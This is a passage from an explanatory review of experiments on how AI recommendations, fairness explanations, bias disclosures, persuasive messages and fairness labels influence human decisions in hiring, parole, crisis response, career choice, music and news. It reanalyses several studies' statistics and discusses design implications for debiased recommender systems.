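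These participants were not judges, and they estimated risks rather than deciding whether to release anyone. Avery and colleagues' newer experiment found a similar pattern among people with hiring experience, who more often rated women below their AI scores. Employers should therefore check both whether a score is fair and how managers use it for each group.

### A score or an instruction

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the wording of advice affects how closely people follow it. The researchers showed 438 clinicians and 516 other people eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline. Each call was about a man in a mental health emergency, whose race and religion were randomly varied. Participants chose whether to send medical help or the police, and were supposed to call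 the police only if the man might turn violent.

Some participants got a direct recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw only a description, such as "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence", and saw no flag if the model would have recommended medical help. For each wording, the model was either fair or more likely to suggest the police for Black and Muslim men.

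Without AI, participants showed no significant bias. When the biased model gave direct recommendations, both clinicians and the other participants had about 1.5 times the odds of calling the police for Black men as for White men. Both groups also called the police more often for Muslim men. These differences disappeared when the same model gave flags instead.

Flags may look like the better design, but they also weakened the fair model's advice. The table shows how much a suggestion of police help raised the odds that participants called the police, where 1 means no effect:

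| | Direct, fair model | Direct, biased model | Flag, fair model | Flag, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Other participants | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

Only clinicians significantly followed the fair model's flags, and they did so less strongly than they followed its direct recommendations. For everyone else, switching to flags removed most of the influence of both good and bad advice. Softening the wording to protect users from a faulty model therefore also loses much of the benefit a corrected model could bring. The flags may have been weak partly because participants saw nothing when the model favoured medical help.

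However, a score alone can strongly influence evaluators. In Avery and colleagues' study, evaluators saw only a score, with no instruction, and their average rating fell from 73 to 56. The AI scores averaged about 31, so their influence was roughly 0.4. Evaluators used the same 0 to 100 scale, which made the score easy to use as a starting point. An employer should check that a tool's typical score is close to its managers' typical rating. Otherwise, applicants with a score could do worse than applicants without one, even if the scores are fair between men and women.

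*Owning Decisions* argues that systems that give descriptive advice leave more of the value judgments to people, but can still favour certain goals through the information they provide. A risk score, for example, draws attention to risk. In Green and Chen's experiments on pretrial release and lending, which *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (NeurIPS) summarises, people who saw risk scores became more averse to risk. Similarly, a hiring score based on past sales could lead managers to neglect teamwork, even if the score treats men and women alike.

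### Advice before or after a first judgment

In the experiments above, participants could see the advice while they were still forming an opinion. An employer could instead ask managers to record their own rating before seeing the score. This should reduce over-reliance, since managers would have to consider the application for themselves, but it may also make a correction less effective. Avery and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Serra-Garcia and Gneezy as evidence that people tend to discount AI feedback that conflicts with an evaluation they have already made.

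Of the 156 participants in Green and Chen's study who described their approach, 79 started from the score and 58 formed their own judgment first. Both groups were equally accurate. But participants chose their own approach, and more careful people may have preferred one of them, so only random assignment could show which order works better.

During a trial, there is a stronger case for asking managers for their own rating before they see the score, because the employer can compare their ratings before and after to see what the advice changed. If a manager rates a woman 60, sees a score of 80 and raises the rating to 72, the employer can count the change as a correction when the score was right and as over-reliance when it was wrong. Asking only a random half of managers for a first rating would also show whether giving one makes them stick to their opinions. Hiding names until managers have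 recorded that rating could prevent some of the bias that the score would otherwise have to correct.

### Requiring a reason for overriding

People may override advice far more often outside experiments. Green and Chen describe how Kentucky began requiring risk assessments to inform all pretrial release decisions in 2011. The assessments recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants, but the actual rate rose only slightly, to 35%, and then declined. Racial disparities did not change. One possible reason judges override more is that they may face public blame for releasing someone dangerous, while an online participant loses only a few cents for a mistake.

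One response is to require a written reason for every override. This might deter careless or prejudiced refusals, and it would give employers a record to review. But it also makes agreeing easier than disagreeing, so tired managers may accept bad advice to avoid the paperwork. For high-risk AI in the EU, placing a heavy burden only on overrides would also be hard to reconcile with the oversight rules described earlier.

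Requiring written reasons may not expose bias either. Green and Chen's participants could have plausibly justified many of their unequal departures by citing a defendant's earlier arrests. Asking people to override only when they feel sure is no safer, because the more confident participants in that experiment were less accurate on average.

Under a fairer rule, managers would write one sentence explaining their decision whether they accept or reject the advice, perhaps only for a random sample of decisions to limit the work. The employer could then compare overrides among applicants with similar scores. If managers reject 14 of 40 women who scored between 75 and 85, but only 8 of 40 men in the same range, the employer should look more closely at the reasons for those 22 rejections. A difference that small can arise by chance, so the employer should collect more decisions before accusing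 anyone of bias.

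## Explaining the correction to users

In the experiments in the previous section, people mostly saw a score or a recommendation without any reason to believe it. A designer can add one of two kinds of reason. A feature-based explanation shows which facts about a case led to the recommendation, such as a student's interest in robotics. A fairness explanation tells the user what bias the designer found, how they measured it, or how they corrected it.

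Either kind of explanation might raise acceptance. But an explanation improves decisions only if it helps people tell good recommendations from bad ones, and experiments so far have found little evidence that it does.

### Five ways to explain one recommendation

Wang and colleagues distinguish five fairness explanations. Suppose a corrected recommender suggests computer science to a woman who likes robotics and logic puzzles, and the old version would have suggested nursing. The designer could tell her any of these things:

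| What the designer explains | Sample sentence |
|---|---|
| Why the old system was unfair | "Our earlier system suggested computer science mostly to men, even when women had similar interests." |
| Which fairness rule the system uses | "We aim to suggest computer science to women and men at the same rate." |
| How the correction works | "We reduced the influence of gender on your profile before matching you with majors." |
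| Why the data are biased | "The system learned from past students' choices, and most of those who chose computer science were men." |
| What changed, side by side | "Your top suggestion is computer science, but without the correction it would have been nursing." |

The designer has to check the claim in each sentence of the explanation. In Wang and colleagues' example of a process explanation, the system "ensures" that people with similar interests get similar suggestions regardless of gender. Their correction lowered measured unfairness by 18%, so "reduced" is accurate but "ensures" would overstate the effect.

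The fairness rule is also easy to misstate. Wang and colleagues' example includes a promise of equal rates for women and men "other things being equal", but demographic parity requires equal rates even if women and men differ in their interests. A student might welcome one rule and object to the other, so the explanation should describe the rule the system follows.

Only the side-by-side comparison shows the student how the correction changed her own results. But it also shows her the uncorrected suggestion, which students in the main experiment preferred on average. Adding the comparison may therefore lower acceptance, although the students who still accept will know what the alternative was.

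### What 20 students said would persuade them

Wang and colleagues invited all 202 participants in the career experiment to a follow-up survey, and 20 replied. Ten were men, eight were women and two were non-binary. They rated their agreement with a series of statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

Five of the statements concerned whether an explanation would help the student understand the system's bias or fairness. The explanation of why the data are biased had the highest average (4.40), followed by the fairness rule (4.35), why the old system was unfair (between 4.15 and 4.35), how the correction works (4.15) and the side-by-side comparison (3.90). Wang and colleagues report that the only significant differences were between the side-by-side comparison and the top two.

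The other seven statements asked what would make the student more likely to accept the recommendations:

| Design choice | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain the bias and the correction, using all five explanations | 4.20 |
| Suggest the field as a minor or interdisciplinary subject | 4.10 |
| Describe how the career could benefit the student, for example financially | 3.85 |
| Describe how debiased recommenders benefit society | 3.50 |
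| Show that more people of the student's gender are entering the field | 3.50 (inferred) |
| Tell success stories about people of the student's gender | 3.30 |
| Give the actual gender figures, if they are less unequal than the student assumed | 3.25 |

Most differences between the top three choices and the other four were significant, but most differences within each group were not. For example, explaining fairness did not clearly beat suggesting a minor (p = 0.358). The p-values appear to be one-sided, because a two-sided test on 20 whole-number answers could not produce some of them. If the tests of the five explanations were also one-sided, a two-sided test would find no significant difference among the explanations.

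These ratings are weak evidence about acceptance. Twenty student volunteers rated descriptions of explanations by how persuasive they would find them. None received an explanation with a real suggestion, so nobody measured whether the explanations worked. They were also the tenth of the original sample who were willing to answer more questions about AI and fairness, so they probably cared about the subject more than most.

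The main experiment gives another reason for caution. Hardly any participants said they avoided careers dominated by the other gender, yet men often turned down careers dominated by women. If students misjudged or misreported this avoidance, they may also be wrong about what would change their minds.

The top-rated choice is also hard to put into practice because it combines all five explanations. A student choosing a major might read one sentence about fairness but skip a page, and the survey did not test whether any single explanation persuades people.

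The students' comments suggest that some of them wanted a different kind of recommendation more than a better explanation. One had already spent three years on a major and would consider the suggested field only as a minor. This fits the main experiment, where most participants were not open to changing majors. A minor is also a smaller commitment than a new degree if the suggestion turns out to be wrong. Another student objected to both gender figures and success stories, saying that they introduce doubt and make the under-represented group look like an anomaly, and wanted to hear only which careers matched their interests.

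### Diversity explanations in a hiring experiment

Uta Wilkens, Immanuel Lutzeyer and three colleagues went further and measured choices in *Augmenting Diversity in Hiring Decisions with Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025). According to ZME Science, 139 people with hiring experience each filled two fictional medical vacancies, one for a chief radiologist with leadership duties and one for a medical technical assistant, making 278 decisions in total. The researchers simulated the AI tool to control everything it displayed.

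For each job, the tool ranked five qualified candidates. Three were men, and the two women were in second and fourth place. The man in first place and the woman in second had almost equal experience, skills and grades. The researchers varied whether the tool gave explanations related to diversity and whether the employer had explicit diversity guidelines.

The diversity explanations raised the odds of choosing a woman by 154%, and the guidelines raised them by 308%. The odds were also 437% higher for the radiologist's job than for the assistant's. These figures sound larger than they are, because odds are not probabilities. If a woman's chance of being chosen is *p*, the odds are p / (1 − p). At a chance of 30%, the odds are 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43. An increase of 154% multiplies them by 2.54:

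0.43 × 2.54 = 1.09, and 1.09 / (1 + 1.09) = 52%

The chance therefore rises from 30% to about 52%, which is less than double. The same percentage increase in odds produces different gains from different starting points:

| Chance of choosing a woman beforehand | With diversity explanations | With diversity guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 31% |
| 30% | 52% | 64% |
| 50% | 72% | 80% |

These are still large effects. Ruhr University Bochum's *Research by Uta Wilkens and Immanuel Lutzeyer honored* (2025) concludes that a reliable AI tool improves diversity only when combined with measures such as these explanations, clear guidelines and a focus on the quality of hires.

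However, the experiment did not test whether the explanations would help managers accept a corrected ranking. The tool put a man first, so anyone who chose a woman was departing from its top recommendation. The explanations did lead people to use a different criterion for a near-tie, which may be exactly what an employer wants.

The explanations and guidelines also made it fairly obvious which choice the researchers or the employer would welcome. An employer in the United States that told managers to prefer a woman because of her sex could violate Title VII, even if the candidates were equally good.

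### A bias chart for parole decisions

Instead of appealing to diversity, a designer can show how biased the AI is. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested this on parole, the early release of a prisoner under supervision. They designed a chart with three parts:

- A dashed line shows how biased the AI is overall and against which ethnic group.
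- Horizontal bars show how much each fact, such as the number of earlier crimes, adds to that bias.
- A pop-up note describes the consequences for the people affected.

The measure behind the chart is the share of parole denials that are correct, meaning that the person would have committed another crime. Say that 70% of an AI's denials are correct for White candidates but only 50% for Black candidates. The overall bias is 20 percentage points. To find out how much earlier crimes contribute, a designer would shuffle that column at random among the candidates, run the AI again and see how much bias remains. In symbols, with *S* for the original bias:

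contribution of a fact = S − average bias after shuffling that fact

If the bias falls to 12 points, earlier crimes contribute 8.

Daish and colleagues recruited 48 Americans without legal expertise, 12 each of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Participants saw each candidate's photograph, name, personal details and criminal record, then granted or denied parole. The researchers copied real defendants' records across race and sex, so that every group of candidates had the same records and reoffended at the same rate.

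Every participant worked under three conditions, in varying order: alone, with an AI recommendation, and with both a recommendation and a bias chart. The researchers simulated the AI and made its recommendations right exactly half of the time. They used random numbers to produce the charts, half of which showed high bias and half low. Neither the recommendations nor the charts could therefore help anyone judge a candidate correctly.

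Overall accuracy stayed at about 60% in all three conditions. But the average difference between a participant's accuracy for Black and for White candidates fell from 26.6 percentage points when participants worked alone to 16.7 with advice and 11.1 with the charts. The average difference in accuracy between male and female candidates fell from 24.5 points to 17.2 and then 11.0. Daish and colleagues conclude that fairness explanations significantly reduced both kinds of bias.

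Participants agreed with the AI in 58.9% of cases without the charts and 56.6% with them, not a significant difference (p = 0.305). They also rated the system less usable with the charts. On a standard usability questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, they gave it 75.8 when working alone, 72.8 with advice and 65.2 with the charts. Boredom may explain some of that drop, since the condition with the charts was the longest. Even after an introductory video, participants identified the amount of bias correctly only 65% of the time, and the direction 60% of the time.

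### How luck alone can produce the same result

Participants judged 8 candidates alone, 16 with advice and 32 with advice and charts. This difference undermines the main result because Daish and colleagues measured bias as the size of each person's accuracy gap between Black and White candidates, ignoring its direction. A participant who was 25 points more accurate about Black candidates counted the same as one who was 25 points more accurate about White candidates. Gaps measured this way are never negative, so gaps due to luck do not cancel out and only get smaller as people judge more candidates.

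The following calculation, which is not in the paper, estimates how large such gaps would be. Take an unbiased participant who judges four Black and four White candidates and has a 60% chance of being right about each. She may still happen to get three right in one group and two in the other, which is a gap of 25 points. The chances of each possible gap are:

| Gap between the two groups | Chance |
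|---|---|
| 0 points | 28% |
| 25 points | 44% |
| 50 points | 21% |
| 75 points | 6% |
| 100 points | 1% |

The average gap is then:

0.44 × 25 + 0.21 × 50 + 0.06 × 75 + 0.01 × 100 = 27 points

So a group of completely unbiased people would appear to have a bias of 27 points. For larger numbers, a good approximation with accuracy *p* and *n* candidates per group is:

average gap ≈ 1.13 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

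Four times as many decisions therefore halve the gap, even if nothing else changes. The exact figures for the experiment are close to the reported ones:

| Condition | Candidates per group | Gap from luck alone (calculated) | Reported race gap | Reported sex gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4 | 26.7 | 26.6 | 24.5 |
| With advice | 8 | 19.2 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| With advice and charts | 16 | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.0 |

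Adding the charts reduced the race gap by 5.6 points, but chance alone would have reduced it by 5.5. With eight decisions, chance would also produce a standard deviation of 22.1 points between participants, the same as the reported figure for race.

Some reported gaps are a little smaller than the calculation predicts, probably because real people do not decide at random. For example, someone who granted parole to every candidate would be right about exactly half of each group, so her gap would be zero.

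The charts concerned only ethnic bias, yet the gap between men and women shrank just as much, which puzzled the researchers. Luck would also explain this result. If the charts had made people think harder about race, one would expect the ethnic gap to shrink more, whereas judging more candidates should shrink both gaps equally.

Daish and colleagues considered this problem and report that, in a simulation with synthetic data before the study, the variability due to the different numbers of decisions was "non-significant". That is hard to reconcile with the calculation. One possible explanation is that the simulation kept the direction of each gap. An unbiased group would then average zero however many candidates it judged. The researchers say they switched to ignoring direction after pilot studies, so that opposite biases would not cancel out.

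A similar problem may affect the finding that participants' parole denials became more accurate. On average, 45.3% of denials were correct when participants worked alone, 53.5% with advice and 62.8% with the charts. The first figure is odd because half of the candidates reoffended and overall accuracy was 60%, so correct denials must have outnumbered wrong ones. An average below 50% could arise if the analysis scored participants zero whenever they denied nobody in some group, which would happen less often with more candidates.

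The charts may still reduce bias, but this experiment cannot show it. The researchers could check by drawing eight comparable decisions at random from each condition and repeating the analysis. Anyone who tests a fairness explanation should give people the same number of cases with and without it.

### The same advice with different explanations

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, avoided this problem by giving everyone the same 14 cases. They paid 600 people to read short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher, with a small bonus for every correct answer. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations, eight of them right and six wrong. The wrong ones all followed stereotypes, labelling female professors as teachers and male teachers as professors.

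A third of the participants saw no explanation. For the others, the interface highlighted the words that most influenced the AI's predictions. One group saw words relevant to the job, such as "research" or "students", from a model that used only such words. The other group saw words associated with gender, such as "she" or "husband", from a different model that made the same predictions.

Neither explanation made people more accurate. Accuracy was 59.5% without an explanation, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words (p = 0.260). The explanations did change how often people overrode the AI, and in which direction. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports a 4.5 percentage point difference in overrides, with more among people who saw gendered words.

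Without an explanation, participants mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers, but only 21.9% of the men professors. Explanations based on gendered words cut this gap from 19.3 points to 9.7, while those based on job-related words widened it. The smaller gap is not enough to show that the gendered explanation worked, because participants became readier to overrule the AI when it called a woman a teacher, whether or not she was one. They also mistook more men professors for teachers. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that the explanations moved errors from one group to another without helping people to find them.

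Sharing errors more equally may sometimes be worthwhile, and is fairer by one common measure, if women professors lose job opportunities because people mistake them for teachers. But a designer should not describe this as better judgment, because participants made just as many mistakes.

Explanations may also make a debiased system seem fairer than it is. In the experiment, participants rated the AI's fairness at 3.53 on a five-point scale when they saw job-related words and 2.54 when they saw gendered ones, although its recommendations were the same. Participants who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for those who gave the highest. A recommender that no longer uses gendered information will give reasons that look relevant. Users may then trust it more, even if other features stand in for gender and its suggestions are as stereotyped as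 before.

### Telling people that the AI is biased

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested the two kinds of explanation separately and together. They asked 350 people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from an AI trained to be biased against women. The profiles stated the applicant's gender for some participants and the applicant's college for others. In the college version, the AI marked down applicants who had attended a women's college.

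Each participant judged ten applicants, five women and five men. The AI predicted that two of the women and three of the men would repay on time. The researchers then disclosed the bias to participants. They gave these approval rates and explained that the rates failed a common legal test, under which one group's rate should be at least 80% of the other's. Some participants also learned which colleges had mostly female students. Everyone then judged another ten applicants.

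More than half of the participants also saw a feature-based explanation for each prediction, with bars showing how much every fact counted for or against the applicant. The results were:

| What participants received | AI used gender | AI used college |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations alone | Noticed the unfairness more, but approved fewer women | Did not notice it more, and approved fewer women |
| Disclosure alone | No significant change | Noticed it more if also told about the colleges, but decided no more fairly |
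| Disclosure added to explanations | Approved more women, but equality of approval rates did not rise significantly | Noticed it more, and approved women and men at more equal rates |
| Both, compared with neither | Noticed it more, but decided no more fairly | Noticed it more, but decided no more fairly |

The first row shows the most troubling result. People who could see that the AI was counting gender against an applicant were more likely to call it unfair, but they also followed it more closely. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations helped people rationalise the AI's predictions, and some participants' written reasons fit that account. One rejected an applicant from a women's college because she "didn't go to a good college". Another, after learning about the bias, wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

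Disclosure mostly undid the harm caused by the explanations. People who received both did not make significantly fairer decisions than people who received neither. The researchers therefore do not recommend the combination for making decisions fairer, but they suggest adding disclosure where a system already gives explanations.

Disclosing the bias worked better with explanations than without them, perhaps because people need to see how a bias affects the case in front of them. Once participants knew that a low mark for a college might really be a low mark for being a woman, the bars in the explanations showed them which women the AI had underrated, which they could not learn from an approval rate for all women. The correction reduced accuracy slightly, by about one percentage point.

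These participants worked with a biased AI. If explanations make people agree more with whatever an AI recommends, they should also make people agree more with a debiased one, which would make the resulting decisions fairer. The experiments did not test this. Over-reliance would also increase, because people would follow the debiased system's mistakes more closely too.

### What to put in the explanation

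An explanation is most useful if it gives people a way to notice that a recommendation is wrong for them. For the student who likes robotics, it might read:

"You said you enjoy robotics and logic puzzles, and many students with those interests choose computer science. Our earlier system suggested it mostly to men, so we reduced the influence of gender. We don't know your grades, your finances or which subjects you have already tried."

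The opening lets her object that she only likes watching robot competitions. The middle sentence is a fairness explanation that makes a claim the designer can support. The end reminds her of what she knows that the system does not. No experiment has tested this combination, so a designer should compare it with a version that leaves out the middle sentence. Without that comparison, the designer could not tell whether a rise in acceptance was due only to the reference to her interests.

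Some corrections use gender to reduce bias, and telling users this may alarm them. Schoeffer and colleagues review several studies in which people disliked an AI's use of gender or race. Their opinions changed when they learned that it made the AI more accurate or equalised its errors between groups. An explanation of such a correction should therefore give the purpose in the same sentence as the method, for example "we use gender only to check that the system makes equally few mistakes about women and men".

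Hiring managers need different information, because a bias may show only across many decisions. An employer could show each manager how often she rejects men and women with similar scores. This resembles the disclosure that Goyal and colleagues tested, but it covers the manager's own decisions as well as the AI's. The employer should link those numbers to the applications behind them, so she can look for women she may have underrated.

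It also helps to compare a real explanation with an empty one, such as "our system selected this major for you using advanced analysis". Schoeffer and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Eiband and others in which explanations with no information could produce about as much trust as real ones. If the empty sentence raises acceptance as much as the fairness explanation, users are responding to the presence of an explanation, not its content.

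Designers should measure acceptance of suitable and unsuitable recommendations separately, whichever versions they compare. If an explanation raises both equally, it has made students more likely to accept recommendations without helping them choose better.

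## Persuasive messages, social norms and fairness labels

A persuasive message, unlike a fairness explanation, may give a reason unrelated to fairness. For example, a music service that wants more plays for little-known artists could say that a critic praised a song, without mentioning that the service reordered the list. It could also attach a fairness label, a short note naming the under-represented group that an item belongs to, such as "by a woman artist". Researchers have tried both, mainly on songs and news articles, where a bad choice wastes a few minutes.

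### Six persuasion strategies for one unknown song

The social psychologist Robert Cialdini sorted the techniques of salespeople, fundraisers and other professional persuaders into six strategies. The table applies each to a song by Ada Lind, an invented singer with 400 listeners.

| Strategy | Why people respond | Example message | Honest only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | They want to return a favour | "Ada Lind is giving this song away as a free download. Will you give it three minutes?" | The download is free |
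| Commitment | They want to act in line with what they said or did before | "You told us you wanted to hear new artists. Here is one." | The user said so |
| Social proof | They take other people's choices as a guide | "Of the 400 people who played this song, 120 saved it." | The numbers come from the service's records |
| Liking | They agree more readily with people they like or resemble | "Ada grew up in Leeds, like you, and records in her kitchen." | Both details are true |
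| Authority | They defer to experts | "A critic at your local paper named this one of the year's best debuts." | The critic did so, and nobody paid for it |
| Scarcity | They value what is rare or running out | "Only 400 people have heard this song. Be one of the first 500." | The count is current |

Social proof suits famous artists better than unknown ones, because a total of 400 listeners looks like a reason to skip the song. If 120 of those listeners saved the song, a message that 30% of listeners saved it sounds better. But an artist's first listeners are often friends and fans, so the share will probably fall once the service recommends the song to strangers.

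In *Do Social Explanations Work?* (2013), 237 students and university staff rated how likely they were to try recommendations shown with different social information. Naming good friends persuaded them more than showing popularity counts or naming randomly chosen friends. Few listeners will have a good friend who knows Ada Lind, though, so a system could rarely use this kind of message to recommend her.

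*Leading the Herd Astray*, by Salganik and Watts, tested how social proof affects behavior in a much larger experiment. Its 12,207 participants listened to and downloaded songs by unknown bands in an online music market. The researchers secretly inverted the popularity figures, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. Social proof can therefore change what people listen to, but because the numbers here were false, a rise in plays doesn't show that a message was true or that the song deserved it.

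### Messages on songs included for fairness

Mousavifar and Vassileva (2022), in *Investigating the Efficacy of Persuasive Strategies on Promoting Fair Recommendations*, studied a music platform that included songs by new artists to give those artists more exposure. They attached persuasive explanations to these songs. Users were more satisfied with the songs that came with an explanation, as measured by their ratings, but a higher rating does not guarantee that anyone will play the song again.

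Mousavifar's master's thesis (2022), which has the same title, compared the strategies that users thought would influence them with the ones that affected their ratings. Users identified influential and uninfluential messages correctly only 38.25% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss if each message counts as one or the other. They underestimated scarcity messages the most, rating them as very unpersuasive even though these messages affected how they rated the new artists' songs.

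Designers therefore can't rely on asking users which message would work. The career survey has the same weakness, since 20 students rated success stories and personal benefits without receiving either.

The thesis also found that users with different demographic characteristics and personalities responded to different messages. A 2023 follow-up by Fatahi, Mousavifar and Vassileva focused on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). According to *Towards Personality-Aware Explanations for Music Recommendations Using Generative AI* (Alves, Jannach and colleagues, 2025), the follow-up also found that people with different traits were receptive to different persuasive messages.

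Building a personalised system on this would be premature. Five traits and six strategies make 30 combinations, and testing each at the 5% level would produce one or two false positives on average even if personality made no difference. A service would also have to ask listeners about their personality or infer it. In the EU, that would bring the service closer to the tailored persuasion that the Commission warns about in its guidelines.

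A plain description of a song may work just as well as one suited to a personality trait. Alves and colleagues asked 348 people, most of them young women, to choose among six recommended songs without seeing the titles or artists. ChatGPT wrote a 50-word explanation for each song. Five explanations each used language suited to one of the personality traits, and the sixth described only features such as rhythm and instruments. Participants then heard the song they had chosen, so the choice had a small real consequence.

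They chose the feature-based explanation most often, and significantly more often than those written for conscientiousness, openness or extraversion. It also received the highest average quality rating (4.35 out of 5). The researchers did not match explanations to participants' personalities, so matched messages might still do better. But like Ada Lind's potential listeners, these people knew nothing about the artist, and they mostly wanted to know how the song sounds.

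### Fairness labels and song rankings

Persuasive messages can promote a song without revealing why the service included it. In *Perceptions of Fairness and its Impact on User Choices in Music Recommendation*, Khan, Herder and colleagues (2026) tested revealing the reason. They asked 28 people living in the Netherlands to rank 20 songs by personal taste. Eight songs were mainstream hits. The other twelve included three from each of four categories: women artists, LGBTQ+ music, older music, and songs in Dutch, French or German.

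Participants next sorted the songs into these categories themselves and compared their answers with the system's. Finally, they saw their own ranking again with the labels added and could change it. Twenty-four of the 28 participants changed nothing, and four made small changes. With 1 as the top of the list, the average position of the songs by women moved from 11.13 to 11.02, and that of the LGBTQ+ songs from 10.42 to 10.21.

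Four people out of 28 is 14%, but with a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be from 4% to 33%. The study also had no comparison group that saw their rankings again without labels. Some people might change a few songs whenever they are asked to look again, so we can't tell whether the labels caused even these four people's changes.

In *The Role of Fairness and Diversity in User Choices and Perceptions*, Dinnissen, Khan and colleagues (2025) gave 18 participants a playlist task, asked them to think aloud and interviewed them in depth. Information about the fairness and diversity of the recommendations made participants reflect on their selections, but they chose according to taste. Some participants made choices that conflicted with the fairness values they had expressed.

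Someone can believe that women artists deserve more exposure and still dislike a particular song by a woman, so this conflict isn't necessarily hypocrisy. A listener who hears a playlist every morning has good reason to choose its songs by taste rather than by their views about the music industry. Eighteen interviews can uncover such reasons, but they can't show how common each one is.

### Familiarity, commitment or the label's content

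Khan and colleagues attribute the unchanged rankings mainly to commitment, people's desire to stay consistent with a choice they have already made. They recommend telling users about fairness before they choose. The interface would also have encouraged participants to keep their rankings, because their earlier order was already in place and they had to drag songs to change it.

Familiarity could also explain it. The researchers deliberately chose well-known songs from hit charts and lists of top artists. People who have heard a Lady Gaga song many times have already decided whether they like it, and a label gives them no reason to reconsider. The experiment with inverted popularity figures suggests that people are easier to influence when they don't know a song.

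The labels gave participants little useful information. Participants had just sorted the same songs into the same categories, so most labels repeated something they had already considered. A label identifying a singer as a woman also gave no evidence that she was under-represented, and as a chart star she had little need of help. One participant objected to such labels altogether: "I typically find it useless to categorize music based on the author's attribute."

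*Effects of Representation Nudges on the Perception of Playlist Recommendations* (Khan, Herder and Kaya, 2025) supports this last explanation. Users appreciated labels if they recognised the labelled group as a minority that needed attention. Some changed their playlists, particularly when the labelled music suited their own preferences. So a label may need to show that the group needs attention, and even then it mainly influences people who might have liked the music anyway.

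One experiment could separate the three causes by randomly varying whether people see labels before or after their first choice, whether the songs are famous or unknown, and whether the label only names a group or also gives its measured share of recommendations. If one of these changes raised the share of people who choose a labelled song from 20% to 30%, the researchers would need about 290 people on each side of the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Since everyone counts in all three comparisons, the experiment would need about 580 people in total, roughly 20 times as many as Khan and colleagues had.

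### A social norm in a news experiment

News researchers have run somewhat larger studies on a similar problem, how to interest readers in articles they would normally skip. Modre, Neidhardt and Nalis (2023), in *Value-Based Nudging in News Recommender Systems*, showed 117 people four articles from an Austrian weekly on each of three topics: climate, migration and veganism. For each topic, one target article differed from the other three in features such as its tone or political perspective. Participants picked the article they would like to read in full.

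The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the target article with no cue, with feedback about their reading habits, or with a social-norm cue. A social norm can be descriptive (what other people do) or injunctive (what they approve of). The social-norm cue combined descriptive text with a picture of joined hands meant to express approval.

| Cue on the target article | People | Target article chosen | Share |
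|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 10 of 114 times | 8.8% |
| Feedback | 48 | 21 of 144 times | 14.6% |
| Social norm | 31 | 22 of 93 times | 23.7% |

Picking at random would select the target article 25% of the time. Readers who saw no cue largely avoided it. The social norm removed most of that avoidance but did not make readers prefer the article.

Modre and colleagues report a significant effect for the social norm (p = 0.002) but not for feedback (p = 0.078). These values match one-sided tests, while two-sided tests on the same counts give about 0.003 and 0.15. Both calculations treat each person's three choices as independent, but someone who chooses one unusual article may well choose another. If the choices correlate at 0.5, the p-value for the social norm rises to about 0.04, so the effect is reasonably convincing but not certain.

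The evidence that norms work better than feedback is weak. The researchers compared each cue with the control group, and a direct comparison between the two cues gives a p-value of about 0.08, even if we treat all choices as independent. The study also put feedback at a disadvantage, because the researchers had no record of what participants had read and gave everyone feedback on hypothetical behaviour. Feedback on readers' actual habits might get a different result.

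Another concern is that the researchers dropped 105 of the 222 responses they collected for being incomplete or too fast. If one of the cues made impatient readers give up, the groups were no longer comparable.

### Messages for news that people avoid

Forstner, Starke and Trattner (2026) set a harder test in *Explanations for Recommended Low-Interest News Articles Fail to Persuade Selective News Avoiders*. They asked American participants to name their favourite and least favourite news categories, then offered them a choice between one article from each. Everyone chose twice, once for serious news such as politics and once for lighter news such as sport. The less appealing article could carry one of five messages:

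| Reason for avoiding news | Message |
|---|---|
| Distrust | "The information in this article has been fact-checked for accuracy" |
| Irrelevance | "This article is recommended by 82% of readers your age in your region" |
| Too much information | "This article breaks the topic into key points without unnecessary details" |
| Negativity | "This article focuses on solutions and constructive ways forward" |
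| None (popularity) | "This article is trending right now" |

The first experiment, with 150 people, compared persuasive messages with a generic one, "You might also like this article". The second, with 200 people, compared slightly shortened versions with no message at all. Participants chose the less appealing article 22.3% of the time in the first experiment and 28.8% in the second. None of the persuasive messages significantly raised that share.

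The message about readers of the same age and region, which was the closest to a social norm, did best in both experiments (28.6% and 34.4%). In the second experiment, each of the six conditions had about 67 of the 400 choices, so the margin of error on a difference between two conditions is about 15 percentage points. That is as large as the effect Modre and colleagues found. The messages may have had a modest effect that these experiments were too small to detect.

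The topic affected participants' choices far more than the message did. They chose public health articles 56.5% of the time even when public health was their least favourite kind of serious news, but sport articles only 15.9% of the time.

Forstner and colleagues emphasise that people who noticed a message were more likely to choose its article. In the first experiment, the odds roughly doubled with each extra point participants gave the message on a five-point scale of how much it grabbed their attention. But participants gave these ratings after choosing. Someone who has just picked an article may remember its message better or look for a reason for the choice, so the result doesn't prove that a more eye-catching message would lead more people to choose the article. To test that, a designer would have to randomly vary the message's size or colour.

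### What carries over to fairness

Both news teams showed their messages before users made a choice. Showing a message early, as Khan and colleagues advise, is therefore sensible but may not be enough when the user strongly prefers something else.

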